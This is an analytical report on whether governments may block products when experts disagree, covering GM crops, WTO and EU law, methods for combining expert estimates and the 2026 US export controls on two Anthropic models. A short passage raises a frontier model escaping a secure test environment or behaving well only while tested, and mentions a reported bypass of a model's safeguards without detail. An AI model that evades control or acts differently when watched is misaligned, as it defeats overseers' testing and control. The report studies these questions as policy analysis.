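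If a law lets an agency ban "dangerous devices" and the agency tries to ban a computer program, a court must decide independently whether a program counts as a device. If it does, the court can still defer to the agency on whether the program is dangerous. Before 2024, the agency might have won on both questions if its answers were reasonable.

Courts still review an agency's policy choices deferentially where Congress has given it discretion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations*. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 2025 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a proposed railway. The Court cited *Baltimore Gas* as "black-letter administrative law", as the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Seven County v. Eagle County* notes. *Marsh* and *Baltimore Gas* therefore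 seem to have survived largely intact.

Bolinder (2026) warns that some judges have combined the two questions, which could bring back deference to agencies on the meaning of the law. The Center for Progressive Reform (2026), which studied the first 14 months after *Loper Bright*, found lower courts still struggling with the new approach.

An American agency would need legal authority to block an AI model, and expert disagreement could not supply it. The 2026 executive order on AI models creates no mandatory permit, so the authority would have to come from elsewhere. If an agency had that authority, courts might defer considerably to its choice between optimistic and worried researchers.

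### How much room disagreement gives

The table compares a government's position when nearly all experts consider a product safe with its position when they are divided. It covers only bans that governments justify on safety grounds.

| Who blocks the product | Experts agree that it is safe | Experts are divided |
|---|---|---|
| A country restricting food imports under WTO rules | The ban fails, because no risk assessment supports it | The ban can stand if qualified scientists assessed the specific risk |
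| EU institutions departing from a scientific committee | They will struggle to find evidence as strong as the committee's | They can follow the more worried experts if they explain why |
| An EU member state making an emergency ban on an authorised GM product | The ban fails | The ban fails without new evidence of a serious risk |
| An American agency with a legal power to ban | A court may well find the ban arbitrary | The agency can rely on its own qualified experts |

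These rules offer some protection against manufactured disagreement. A government that cites a dissenter who has no relevant training or has never studied the product is likely to lose before a WTO panel. The rules offer less protection when an interested party funds a careful minority study by a well-qualified scientist, because the tests mainly concern the quality of the work.

The law does less to stop a minister from using real disagreement among experts as cover for a political decision. In the hormones case, a WTO panel required evidence that European officials had actually considered a risk assessment when they made or maintained the ban. The WTO's Appellate Body rejected this requirement and held that the assessment only has to support the ban. A country can therefore ban a product for political reasons and find its scientific justification later. American courts, by contrast, generally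 judge an agency by the reasons it gave when it acted, and EU institutions have to state their reasons in the decision itself. But an official can still give sound reasons that aren't the real ones, and judges will rarely find out.

### Blocking a product for social or ethical reasons

EU food law lets the Commission consider "other legitimate factors", such as ethical or economic concerns. Unlike the precautionary principle, these do not depend on scientific uncertainty, so the Commission could in principle accept that a maize variety is completely safe and still refuse to authorise it.

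Such a refusal would need different evidence from a safety ban. To protect farmers who keep their fields free of GM plants, the Commission would have to show what the maize would cost them, and toxicology would be irrelevant. It would also have to consider milder measures. A label might be enough to protect consumer choice, and a minimum distance between fields might be enough to deal with stray pollen.

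The Commission has avoided such refusals, but national governments can already ban the cultivation of an authorised crop under Directive 2015/412.

WTO rules also let each country decide, based on its own values, how much risk to accept. The WTO's Appellate Body calls this decision a government's "prerogative". A country may insist on an extremely low risk from food additives even if most scientists would tolerate more. But it still has to show that there is a risk to reduce, and it may not set arbitrarily different standards for similar risks if the differences discriminate against imports or disguise a trade barrier.

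A ban that has nothing to do with health falls outside the SPS Agreement, and a government can defend it under the general trade rules, which include an exception for public morals. The EU used this exception to defend its ban on seal products, citing public concern about cruelty to seals. In 2014 the Appellate Body accepted this aim but found that the EU had applied its exemption for Inuit hunters unfairly. A government that openly bans a food on moral grounds may therefore have a better case than one that presents the same objection as a weak claim about safety.

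In the United States, an agency can consider only the factors that Congress allows. If a law requires it to judge a product on safety alone, it cannot reject the product because many voters find it distasteful. Congress could ban the product for that reason without scientific support, within the limits of the Constitution.

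## Is a veto more legitimate when experts disagree?

A veto can be lawful without being justified. Disagreement among experts helps to justify one, because if the evidence doesn't show whether a product is safe, somebody has to choose between the risk of approving a harmful product and the risk of refusing a safe one, and voters can remove a minister who chooses badly. A government that overrides a firm consensus on safety cannot use that argument. It may still have a good case if it accepts the experts' finding and refuses the product for another reason, such as harm to small farms.

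### Which mistake to risk

Philosophers call the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a scientific claim "inductive risk". No evidence makes such a claim certain, so somebody has to decide how much is enough. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that the answer depends on how serious a mistake would be. People should want strong evidence before they accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison, but they need much less to accept that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

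Scientists face the same choice in the middle of their work. Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* shows this with a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They gave rats dioxin for two years and then looked for tumours in slides of the animals' livers. Pathologists re-examined the same slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 for the paper industry, and the tumour counts differed each time. The seven pathologists of 1990 could not readily agree, so they voted and counted four votes out of seven as a consensus.

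A pathologist who calls every doubtful growth harmless will miss some cancers. Dioxin will then look safer than it is, and officials may allow too much of it. If she calls every doubtful growth a cancer, companies may have to pay for unnecessary controls. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the 1990 count.

Toxicologists also disagreed about whether dioxin has a safe dose. The rats on the lowest dose had no clear increase in cancer, but with only 50 female rats at each dose, the study could not have detected a rise of one percentage point. Countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, such as the United States. A larger study would have reduced both kinds of error, but even one with 200 rats cost about $3 million.

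Some philosophers think scientists can avoid such choices by reporting a probability and leaving the decision to others. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 1% has already accepted the claim that 1% is the right figure, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Douglas points out that officials cannot weigh a risk they never hear about, such as the risk created by a pathologist's habit of calling doubtful growths harmless.

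She concludes that the scientists themselves have to consider the consequences of error. This is in tension with the claim that elected officials, who did not examine the slides, should make the choice. The pathologists could reconcile the two by reporting how many slides were doubtful and calculating the risk under each reading of them, so that the minister understands the options.

The more experts disagree, the more such a choice can depend on values. Suppose three ministers consider the hypothetical product from earlier, which would bring a benefit of 1. They rate the loss from a disaster at 10, 100 and 500, so they would refuse the product if the chance of disaster were above 10%, 1% and 0.2% respectively. If every expert puts the chance at 0.1%, all three approve it. If half the experts put it at 5%, any minister who believes them will refuse the product, except the one who rates the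 loss at 10.

Inductive risk therefore does little to justify a veto when experts agree and have good reason to be confident. Douglas accepts that there is little point in considering the consequences of a mistake when a scientist has virtually no chance of being wrong, just as people don't plan their day around meteorites. A minister could still refuse a product that every expert considers safe by rating the possible loss at several thousand, but she would have to explain why she accepts similar risks from other products.

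### Why the choice belongs to officials

In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, the philosopher Cristina Lafont (2020) argues that a majority that imposes a law owes a justification to everyone who must obey it, because political decisions force people to do things. On her account, scientists may ignore a discredited theory to reach the truth faster, but a majority has to answer people's objections even if it finds them wrong-headed.

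She objects to "blind deference", which means leaving a political decision to someone without any reason to expect that they will decide as one would with the relevant information. A shopper who knows no toxicology can sensibly rely on EFSA to tell her whether a maize is poisonous without deferring blindly, because she and EFSA's scientists both want to avoid poison. She has much less reason to think that they share her view of how much risk cheaper animal feed is worth.

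Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, has argued that scientists should study the questions that citizens would choose together if they were well informed. If policy had to meet a similar standard, a popular ban based on a false rumour would fail, while an unpopular ban might pass. But nobody can observe this imaginary debate, so a minister can always claim that it would have supported his decision. A real citizens' forum would be an imperfect substitute, because King, Morgan-Olsen and Wong, in *Identifying Difference, Engaging Dissent*, find systematic barriers to inclusive deliberation in both science and politics.

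Sheila Jasanoff compared the politics of biotechnology in the United States, Britain and Germany in *Designs on Nature* (2005). She found that countries have different established ways of testing claims to knowledge, which she calls "civic epistemologies". If she is right, an assessment that satisfies people in one country may not satisfy people in another, even if the toxicology is the same. This helps to explain why people distrust an assessment, but their distrust can still be mistaken.

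The argument from accountability also has a weakness, because it depends on an official making the decision and answering for it. EU ministers who abstained on GM crops could tell voters they had never backed the crops, and when the votes deadlocked, each institution could blame another. A veto is hard to defend as the choice of accountable politicians if none of them admits to making it.

### Refusing a product that everyone agrees is safe

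Scientists may agree that a variety of maize is safe to eat, but that doesn't settle whether a country should grow it. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, says scientists have no special expertise in the value judgements that enter applied science, and that ordinary citizens may criticise them. Lafont (2020), in *A militant defence of democracy*, agrees with Rawls that a wrong decision can still be legitimate, but she also wants institutions that let people reopen the debate.

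A farm minister might say that she accepts EFSA's finding but is refusing the maize because stray pollen would make organic farmers lose customers. Her opponents can then measure how far the pollen travels, propose a minimum distance between fields, or argue that cheap feed matters more, and voters know what trade-off she has made.

Suppose she has the same motive but says the maize may cause cancer. Scientists may spend years on feeding trials that could never change her mind, while people who already eat the maize worry needlessly. If the trials find no harm, she has to name another danger. By Lafont's standard, she has failed the people who must obey the ban, because they have never heard the real reason for it.

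One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the minister would still refuse the maize if every expert were certain it was safe. If she would, safety isn't her reason. The same question is useful when experts disagree, because a minister can then cite sound studies to hide her real motive. According to *Understanding Civility*, policymakers fail at public justification when they pick the scientific conclusions that suit their party and don't acknowledge the others.

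A minister might reply that the law gave her no honest alternative. That was partly true of GM food, because trade rules encouraged governments to present their worries as doubts about safety. The excuse has been weaker for bans on growing GM crops since 2015, when the EU began to allow national bans for reasons other than safety.

Facts and values are also hard to separate completely. *Science, Policy, and the Transparency of Values* recounts a dispute about endocrine disrupters, chemicals that interfere with hormones, in which scientists accused a journal editorial's writers of blurring science with political choices. If Douglas is right, some blurring is unavoidable. But a minister can still say which of her reasons depend on the disputed science.

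An openly stated reason can be a bad one. If a minister admitted that she was blocking a safe vaccine to protect a local manufacturer, patients could rightly object. A refusal needs a stronger reason the more it harms people who have no good substitute. Europeans who cannot buy one variety of GM maize can eat something else, but a patient who cannot get the only effective medicine may die.

### How voters can tell whether experts are divided

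If so much depends on whether experts disagree, voters need a way to check. Anderson thinks anyone with a secondary education and access to the web can do this without understanding the science. They can look at whether a scientist is trained and active in the field, whether she has a conflict of interest or a record of misleading claims, and whether she answers her critics.

Anderson illustrates the last test with a man who denies evolution and says there are no fossils of creatures halfway between one species and another. A palaeontologist describes a series of such fossils, from a four-legged land animal to the modern whale, and the man just repeats his claim. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can see that he hasn't answered the palaeontologist.

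Anderson suggests checking for a consensus by looking at reviews of the research, surveys of specialists and reports by bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences. These sources point to a consensus that GM food is safe to eat. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who disagree about catastrophic AI risk, would both rank near the top of her scale of expertise, and surveys show a wide spread of estimates of that risk, so a voter can reasonably conclude that the experts are divided. The test for conflicts of interest is less helpful here, since many well-informed researchers, both worried and unworried, have worked for companies that develop AI.

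Anderson admits that many Americans don't use this ability. She blames irresponsible media, social circles in which everyone supports the same party, and a tendency to distrust experts whose findings offend one's values. A minister who misrepresents what experts think may therefore get away with it, even though any voter could discover the misrepresentation in an afternoon.

Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement until a consensus forms. A voter can do that, but when a product needs approval before sale, a minister who suspends judgement keeps it off the market.

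### Disagreement does not favour caution by itself

A minister who refuses a product because experts disagree has to explain why their disagreement wasn't a reason to approve it. If half of the experts call a medicine dangerous and half call it safe, neither approval nor refusal follows from their advice, so she may be cautious but doesn't have to be.

An official needs reasons beyond expert disagreement to justify a veto, and those reasons differ from product to product. If a new weedkiller might permanently poison the groundwater, and existing ones work well enough, a veto may be justified because a few years' delay would do little harm and could prevent lasting damage. If the product is a cancer drug for patients who have no other treatment, approval may be justified even when experts are just as divided, because the patients would bear most of the risk and many would die waiting.

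Frontier AI could cause losses as large and irreversible as any, which is a strong argument for caution. But delaying it could also postpone medical discoveries and might give less careful developers elsewhere the lead. A government that justifies a veto only by citing disagreement among researchers has not yet addressed the risks of delay.

### Doubt made to order

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway described how a small group of scientists, some with ties to the tobacco industry, challenged the evidence on smoking, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. In a 1969 memo, a tobacco company had written, "Doubt is our product." The scientists rarely had to win the argument, because governments had a reason to wait as long as the public thought that experts were still divided.

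If politicians and voters treat every dispute among experts as a good reason for a veto, interested parties will pay for more disputes, and opponents of a new product could use them to keep it off the market.

Ignoring dissent below some high threshold, or acting only when scientists are nearly unanimous, is an obvious defence but creates a different problem. Beatty and Moore (2010), in *Should We Aim for Consensus?*, argue that demanding unanimity is "pernicious" because it encourages scientists to hide real disagreement to protect their authority. It also favours the status quo, according to excerpts from their paper in Gibson's *Scientists speaking with one voice* (2015).

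Unanimous votes at the FDA became much rarer once committee members voted simultaneously, probably because some members had been following the colleagues who voted before them. Beatty explains in *Consensus* that "consensus" on the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, means that nobody openly objects. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how far the members agree.

Beatty and Moore would have more confidence in a conclusion that had survived the objections of a well-informed minority. They want the dissenters to be able to say that the majority heard them out, and that they still disagree but are willing to let the conclusion stand as the group's. A minister who overrode such a panel would find it harder to claim that it had ignored the other side.

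Another defence against manufactured doubt is to discourage dissenters. *The Science Police*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, shows how this can go wrong. In 2013 the ecologist Mark Vellend submitted a paper to *Nature* whose findings challenged a central belief in conservation biology. One reviewer argued that its "large policy implications" meant it had to meet a higher standard for acceptance. If journals apply a stricter standard to inconvenient results, the published research will show more agreement than the evidence supports.

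De Melo-Martín and Intemann (2012) point out in *Scientific dissent and public policy* that dissent exposes bad methods and unjustified assumptions. In *Who's Afraid of Dissent?*, they accept that industries and think tanks have funded research to create doubt and stall regulation, but call it "both misguided and dangerous" to target dissent for that reason. They seem right about the danger, because the people who decide which dissent is harmful may be the ones whose work the dissenters criticise.

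Experts in a politicised field may also be quick to dismiss their critics. Beebe, Baghramian and colleagues, in *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement*, surveyed 457 climate scientists and 99 astrophysicists who study cosmic rays. The climate scientists were more inclined than the astrophysicists to doubt that colleagues who rejected the dominant theories were as well informed as they were. This may be a sensible response to the many unqualified commentators on climate, and the difference may also arise because cosmic-ray physics is less certain. But it could make climate scientists less likely to listen to a qualified dissenter.

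Making the dissenters write down their reasons is safer. Dang (2023), in *Minority Reports*, proposes that scientific groups without a consensus publish a minority report alongside the majority's. According to *Information and deliberation in the Covid-19 crisis and in the climate crisis*, Pamuk suggests something similar, modelled on the dissenting opinions of US Supreme Court judges. Dang considers the objection that minority reports would give fringe views a platform. They might, and a lobby group would certainly quote them, but other scientists could check a written argument, whereas they can do little about a rumour that some experts have doubts.

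The number of dissenters matters less than the evidence they have, since a company can hire three toxicologists much more easily than it can produce three independent lines of evidence. Hawks reports in *consilience convergence and consensus* that Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, says the public mistakes "consensus" for something like the result of an opinion poll. Scientists use the word to mean that independent lines of evidence have led to the same conclusion.

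### The average can decide the case

Even if every expert is honest, officials have to combine their estimates, and the method they choose can determine whether they approve the product. In the earlier example, the product has a benefit of 1 and a possible loss of 100, and half the experts put the probability of disaster at 0.001 and half at 0.05. Officials could use the arithmetic mean, which is the ordinary average, or the geometric mean, which is the square root of the two estimates multiplied together.

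| Method | Combined probability | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.0255 | 2.55 | Refuse |
| Geometric mean | About 0.0071 | About 0.71 | Approve |

The arithmetic mean makes sense if the two groups have different theories and the official thinks each equally likely to be right. For her, there is then a 50% chance that the danger is 0.001 and a 50% chance that it is 0.05, which averages to 0.0255. The drawback is that the higher estimate largely determines the result, which is about half the worried group's figure but more than 25 times the other group's.

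The geometric mean makes more sense if everyone accepts the same theory but has only rough measurements, so that any estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. It differs from each group's estimate by a factor of about seven. Strictly, an official should take the geometric mean of the odds instead of the probabilities, because otherwise the chances of disaster and of no disaster don't add up to 100%. That gives an expected loss of 0.72 and leads to the same decision.

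Averaging the odds also gives the official the same answer whether the experts revise their estimates in light of new evidence before she combines them or she revises the combined figure herself. Suppose a new test gives a result that is twice as likely if the product is dangerous as if it is safe. With the arithmetic mean, she would get 4.9% one way and 5.0% the other. The gap is small here, but the order of the steps shouldn't affect the estimate at all.

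Either method can give a single expert too much influence. Suppose nine experts out of ten say 0.001 and the tenth says 0.1. The arithmetic mean gives an expected loss of 1.09, so the official refuses the product because of one person. Now suppose nine say 0.05 and the tenth says one in a billion. The geometric mean gives an expected loss of about 0.85, so she approves a product that nine of her ten advisers consider far too dangerous. A single estimate of exactly zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other experts estimated.

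For catastrophic AI risk, the arithmetic mean seems the better starting point because researchers disagree mainly about which theory is right, for example about whether advanced AI systems will have goals of their own. But the mean depends heavily on the highest estimates, which are no easier to check than the rest. An official should at least choose her method before she sees the numbers, and publish the results of both methods. If the two lead to different decisions, she cannot claim that the experts' estimates alone determined hers.

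### When each kind of veto is defensible

A government that blocks a product because experts are divided has to show that the disagreement is real. If it blocks a product that experts agree is safe, it has to show that it objects for a reason other than safety. In either case, it should say what would change its decision.

| | Experts are divided | Experts agree that the product is safe |
|---|---|---|
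| **What the government says about the science** | Qualified scientists have studied this danger, answered their critics, and still think it serious | It accepts that the product is safe |
| **The reason it gives** | Why it would rather risk losing the benefits than risk the harm | What the product would damage, and why that matters more than the benefits |
| **When it reviews the veto** | On a fixed date, or sooner if an important study is finished | On a fixed date, or sooner if somebody finds a milder way to prevent the damage |
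| **What evidence would end the veto** | Results that answer the worried scientists' objections | Evidence that the damage is small or avoidable |

The European moratorium on GM crops meets none of the criteria for a legitimate veto. No institution formally adopted it, so it had no official reason and no date for review. A national ban on growing an authorised crop can meet them much better, because the government has to give reasons other than the risks that EFSA assesses.

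Setting a review date achieves little if officials can ignore the findings. Maize 1507 was still waiting for a decision after EFSA had re-examined it and stood by its favourable conclusion. A government that blocks a product until scientists finish a study should commit to lifting the block if they find no danger, or explain publicly what other reason it has.

Setting a condition for lifting a veto is harder with frontier AI, because no study can show that a future system will never escape human control. A government could set a narrower condition, such as independent testers failing to get a model to break out of a secure test environment. Worried researchers might reply that a capable model could behave well only during testing. The government would then have to decide whether passing the test was enough or the veto was in effect an indefinite ban, and it should tell the developer which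 before the developer works for a year to pass.

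## What have the first government blocks on frontier AI models shown?

The US government first blocked frontier AI models in June 2026, when it used export controls against two Anthropic systems, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. More than a hundred security specialists asked it to reverse the decision, and it lifted the controls after 18 days. Officials can evidently keep a model off the market without a formal approval requirement. It is much harder to judge whether they overrode an expert consensus, because they did not publish their evidence.

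AI researchers had already argued in public over a proposed law in 2024, and that time the politician who had to decide chose not to regulate.

### California's safety bill

California state senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of advanced AI models to write plans for preventing catastrophes and submit them to the state's attorney general. The attorney general could have held a developer liable if a model under its direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Developers would also have needed a way to switch such models off, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

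The bill would not have required AI models to be approved. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) stressed that the bill contained no licensing regime and called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation".

Equally prominent researchers opposed the bill, including Yann LeCun, the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng, the founder of Google Brain, as did large technology companies, venture capitalists and open-source groups (Fortune, 2024). Opponents thought its language was too vague. Bengio (2024) publicly answered Li, defending the bill as a "light touch and measured first step". Some employees of leading AI companies signed a statement supporting the bill, although OpenAI opposed it, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024).

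Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He rejected a safety law and left the products alone, so this was not a political veto in the sense used here. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill applied strict standards to large systems even when they performed basic tasks, and he wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of how AI was developing. He turned to Li, one of the bill's opponents, for help with that analysis, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Wiener replied in a California State Senate press release that leading AI researchers had helped to shape the bill, and that developers now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

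Newsom could have found eminent researchers to support either decision, but his stated reasons did not depend on their disagreement. He accepted that the danger was real but rejected the bill as a way to address it. Silicon Valley's opposition might also have been enough to defeat the bill without Li or LeCun. Developers could keep releasing models while politicians looked for a better bill.

### A voluntary review

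President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, was a scaled-back version of a draft he had planned to sign on May 21. He rejected the draft hours before the planned signing, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's analysis, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Under the text in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers can submit such a model for the voluntary 30-day review and work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who get early access.

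The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if a major developer declined to take part or the review was too short to find the dangers. Ten days after signing the order, the administration used a power that did not depend on voluntary participation.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected customers because it is good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had extra safeguards against being used for hacking.

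On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model, whether they were in the United States or abroad. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic nevertheless disabled both models for every customer, saying this was necessary to comply. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

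The government acted after Amazon reported what it believed was a way around Fable's safeguards, according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. Officials also worried that people in China could gain access to Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

Anthropic disputed the danger the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the order gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic had reviewed a report it believed had prompted the order, and found that other companies' public models could do the same things. It admitted that no developer could make its safeguards perfect, and argued that banning models for such minor weaknesses would halt nearly all new releases. But it said the government should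 be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic was losing business, so its account needs independent support. *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (2026), organised by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, provided some on June 14. The signatories accepted that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws, but said that they were "not uniquely good". They argued that security teams needed the best tools to repair their own software, and that Chinese models were only months behind.

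They asked the government to lift the controls and to assess AI risks openly in future. Not all of them thought AI regulation was a good idea, but they wrote that any regulation should rest on scientific evaluations, come from a democratic rule-making process, give companies time to fix problems, and restrict models no more than public safety requires.

The letter had 54 signatories at first, according to Infosecurity Magazine. SC Media soon counted 126, and Axios reported nearly 150 on June 16.

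On June 26 the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. According to CNA, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that officials had worked with the company for two weeks "to analyze and approve Fable 5", although the model had needed no approval when Anthropic released it.

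### Did the government override a consensus?

Most of the specialists who spoke publicly opposed the block, but nobody surveyed the profession. The letter, like the statement denying a consensus on GM food, cannot show how many people declined to sign.

Many of the signatories were well qualified. SC Media counted at least 26 current and former security chiefs and 21 chief executives. Others, including a law professor, had less relevant expertise. Some worked for security companies, which had a commercial interest in keeping powerful models available. A Google engineer also signed. Google competes with Anthropic, but it had its own reasons to dislike the precedent.

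SC Media quoted two critics of the letter. The security veteran Davi Ottenheimer opposed the controls but accused some signatories of playing down hacking abilities they had previously presented as a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, said the letter's claims contradicted each other and pointed out that most defenders could not use Mythos anyway.

The central dispute was whether other public models could do everything that Amazon had made Fable do. If they could, blocking Fable would protect very little. Officials could have tested this by running the same tasks on several models, and could have published the scores without explaining how to get round the safeguards. This made the dispute much easier to settle than the one over catastrophic AI risk.

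Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, said she had seen a copy of Amazon's findings and that they concerned defensive work rather than mass exploitation. An outside researcher had helped Anthropic assess the findings, and Axios reported that the administration was calling this researcher a "radical Democrat". Even if true, that had no bearing on whether the researcher had read the findings correctly.

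The government may still have had a good reason it could not reveal. If intelligence officers had evidence that a hostile state was about to exploit Fable, the signatories could not have known. Specialists inside and outside the government would then have been judging different evidence, so their disagreement would not show that experts were divided in the sense used here.

The order was a political veto if the government's own analysts had found no serious danger, but not if they had recommended it. Outsiders cannot tell which happened. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, might have published an assessment to compare with the order. But shortly after Trump signed the June 2 order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026).

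An earlier quarrel may also have influenced the decision. ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) recounts that Anthropic had sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or the surveillance of Americans, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had responded by trying to declare the company a supply chain risk. But hostility to Anthropic cannot fully explain the government's behaviour that month, because it also asked OpenAI to hold back a model.

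### A request instead of an order

OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and released the model only to a small group of vetted partners. This restricted release lasted two weeks, according to De Mooy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but objected to "the government picking the customers". The company added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

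No law required OpenAI to agree, but the government had just shut off a competitor's best models. De Mooy thinks AI companies probably complied because resisting would have been worse for them.

A researcher who counted only formal orders would miss the delay to GPT-5.6. Europe's informal moratorium on GM crops posed a similar problem. If American officials come to rely on private requests, outsiders may not know how many models the government has delayed.

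The framework for voluntary reviews was due by August 1, but the White House decided to keep it secret. In September a coalition including the consumer group Public Citizen and the free-market R Street Institute called for its release in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Conner noted that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

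De Mooy accepts that the government may need to review powerful models before release and to classify some of its tests. But she points out that export-control rules have long stated publicly which products they cover, for instance by specifying the strength of their encryption. AI developers could likewise learn which abilities trigger a review without seeing the test questions.

She also argues that if the 30 days run out, the developer should be free to release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why. The government had not published its criteria for choosing the roughly 100 organisations that had early access in August, so a hospital or small company left off the list would not know how to get onto it.

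### Why the block ended so quickly

Pioneer waited more than fifteen years for a decision on maize 1507, while Anthropic waited 18 days. The default outcome does not explain the difference, because Anthropic also needed officials to act once the export controls were in force. If officials had done nothing, foreign users would have stayed cut off from both models indefinitely.

The Commerce Department could lift the controls without needing a qualified majority of 28 governments. It was also clear which officials were responsible, whereas European ministers and the Commission could blame each other.

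People were already using Fable when the government blocked it. Anthropic said the government was recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". European farmers had never planted maize 1507 commercially, so not having it did not disrupt their work. Glyphosate, which farmers already relied on, also fared better than GM crops.

The company could also try to answer the US government's objection by working on the safeguards or showing that the danger was small. Pioneer could not have satisfied Austria this way, because Austria opposed every GM crop.

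A short block can be expensive in a fast-moving industry. If a model stays competitive for six months, 18 days is a tenth of its commercial life. The order could also affect later models. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent against American models doing defensive security research, and Moussouris said that any fix would make Fable less useful to defenders. To avoid a similar order, a developer might remove useful abilities before release, and nobody would record that as a veto. Seed companies made a similar choice in Europe, where they largely stopped applying to grow GM crops.

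### Calls to slow down

Three months later the president refused to slow AI development when several of its leaders said they wanted a more measured pace. On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating with other countries. He committed Anthropic to taking the first step on its own.

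Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, ETV Bharat reported.

Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and at the end of the month promised never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News and the Associated Press.

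The government did not consistently follow either the reassuring specialists or the worried ones. It kept Fable offline in June despite the reassurances, and it took the September proposals less seriously than the worried specialists would have wanted. Its decisions might instead reflect a wish to stay ahead of China, since both restricting foreign access to a powerful model and refusing to slow down could serve that aim. This is only a guess about motives, and two episodes are too few to test it.

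The September episode is also a poor guide to how politicians treat independent experts. Amodei and Altman understand AI very well, but they run competing companies, and a leading company may benefit if everybody slows down. They could also have slowed their own work without the president's permission, though each might have feared that the others would carry on.

### Who would decide under the proposed laws

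Members of Congress have proposed several ways to stop a dangerous model. The proposals differ mainly in whether a developer must wait for permission or the government must act to stop the model. The table compares them with the voluntary review already in place.

| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | If no decision comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Executive Order 14409** (in force, voluntary) | The developer, after any review it agrees to | Classified tests of hacking ability | Nothing legally prevents release |
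| **American AI Security Act** | The NSA, whose recommendations the developer must generally carry out | Access to the model, with details of its training, safety tests and planned use | The developer may release the model once the deadline passes |
| **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act** | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Inspections against the department's safety requirements | The model stays unreleased |
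| **Anthropic's draft bill** | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | The model stays available |
| **FRONTIER Act** | The Commerce Secretary | A finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" | The model stays available |
| **Senate draft** | The government, with a right to challenge it in federal court | Not settled | Probably stays available, because the power is to block |

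Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would look for AI abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Josh Gottheimer, one of its sponsors, argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk.

Because the review has a deadline, a few hesitant officials could not leave a model waiting for years. The deadline would also allow a dangerous model to be released if the NSA had too few testers to finish in time. The deadline's effect would depend largely on whether a request for missing information paused the countdown, as it does in EFSA's assessments of GM crops.

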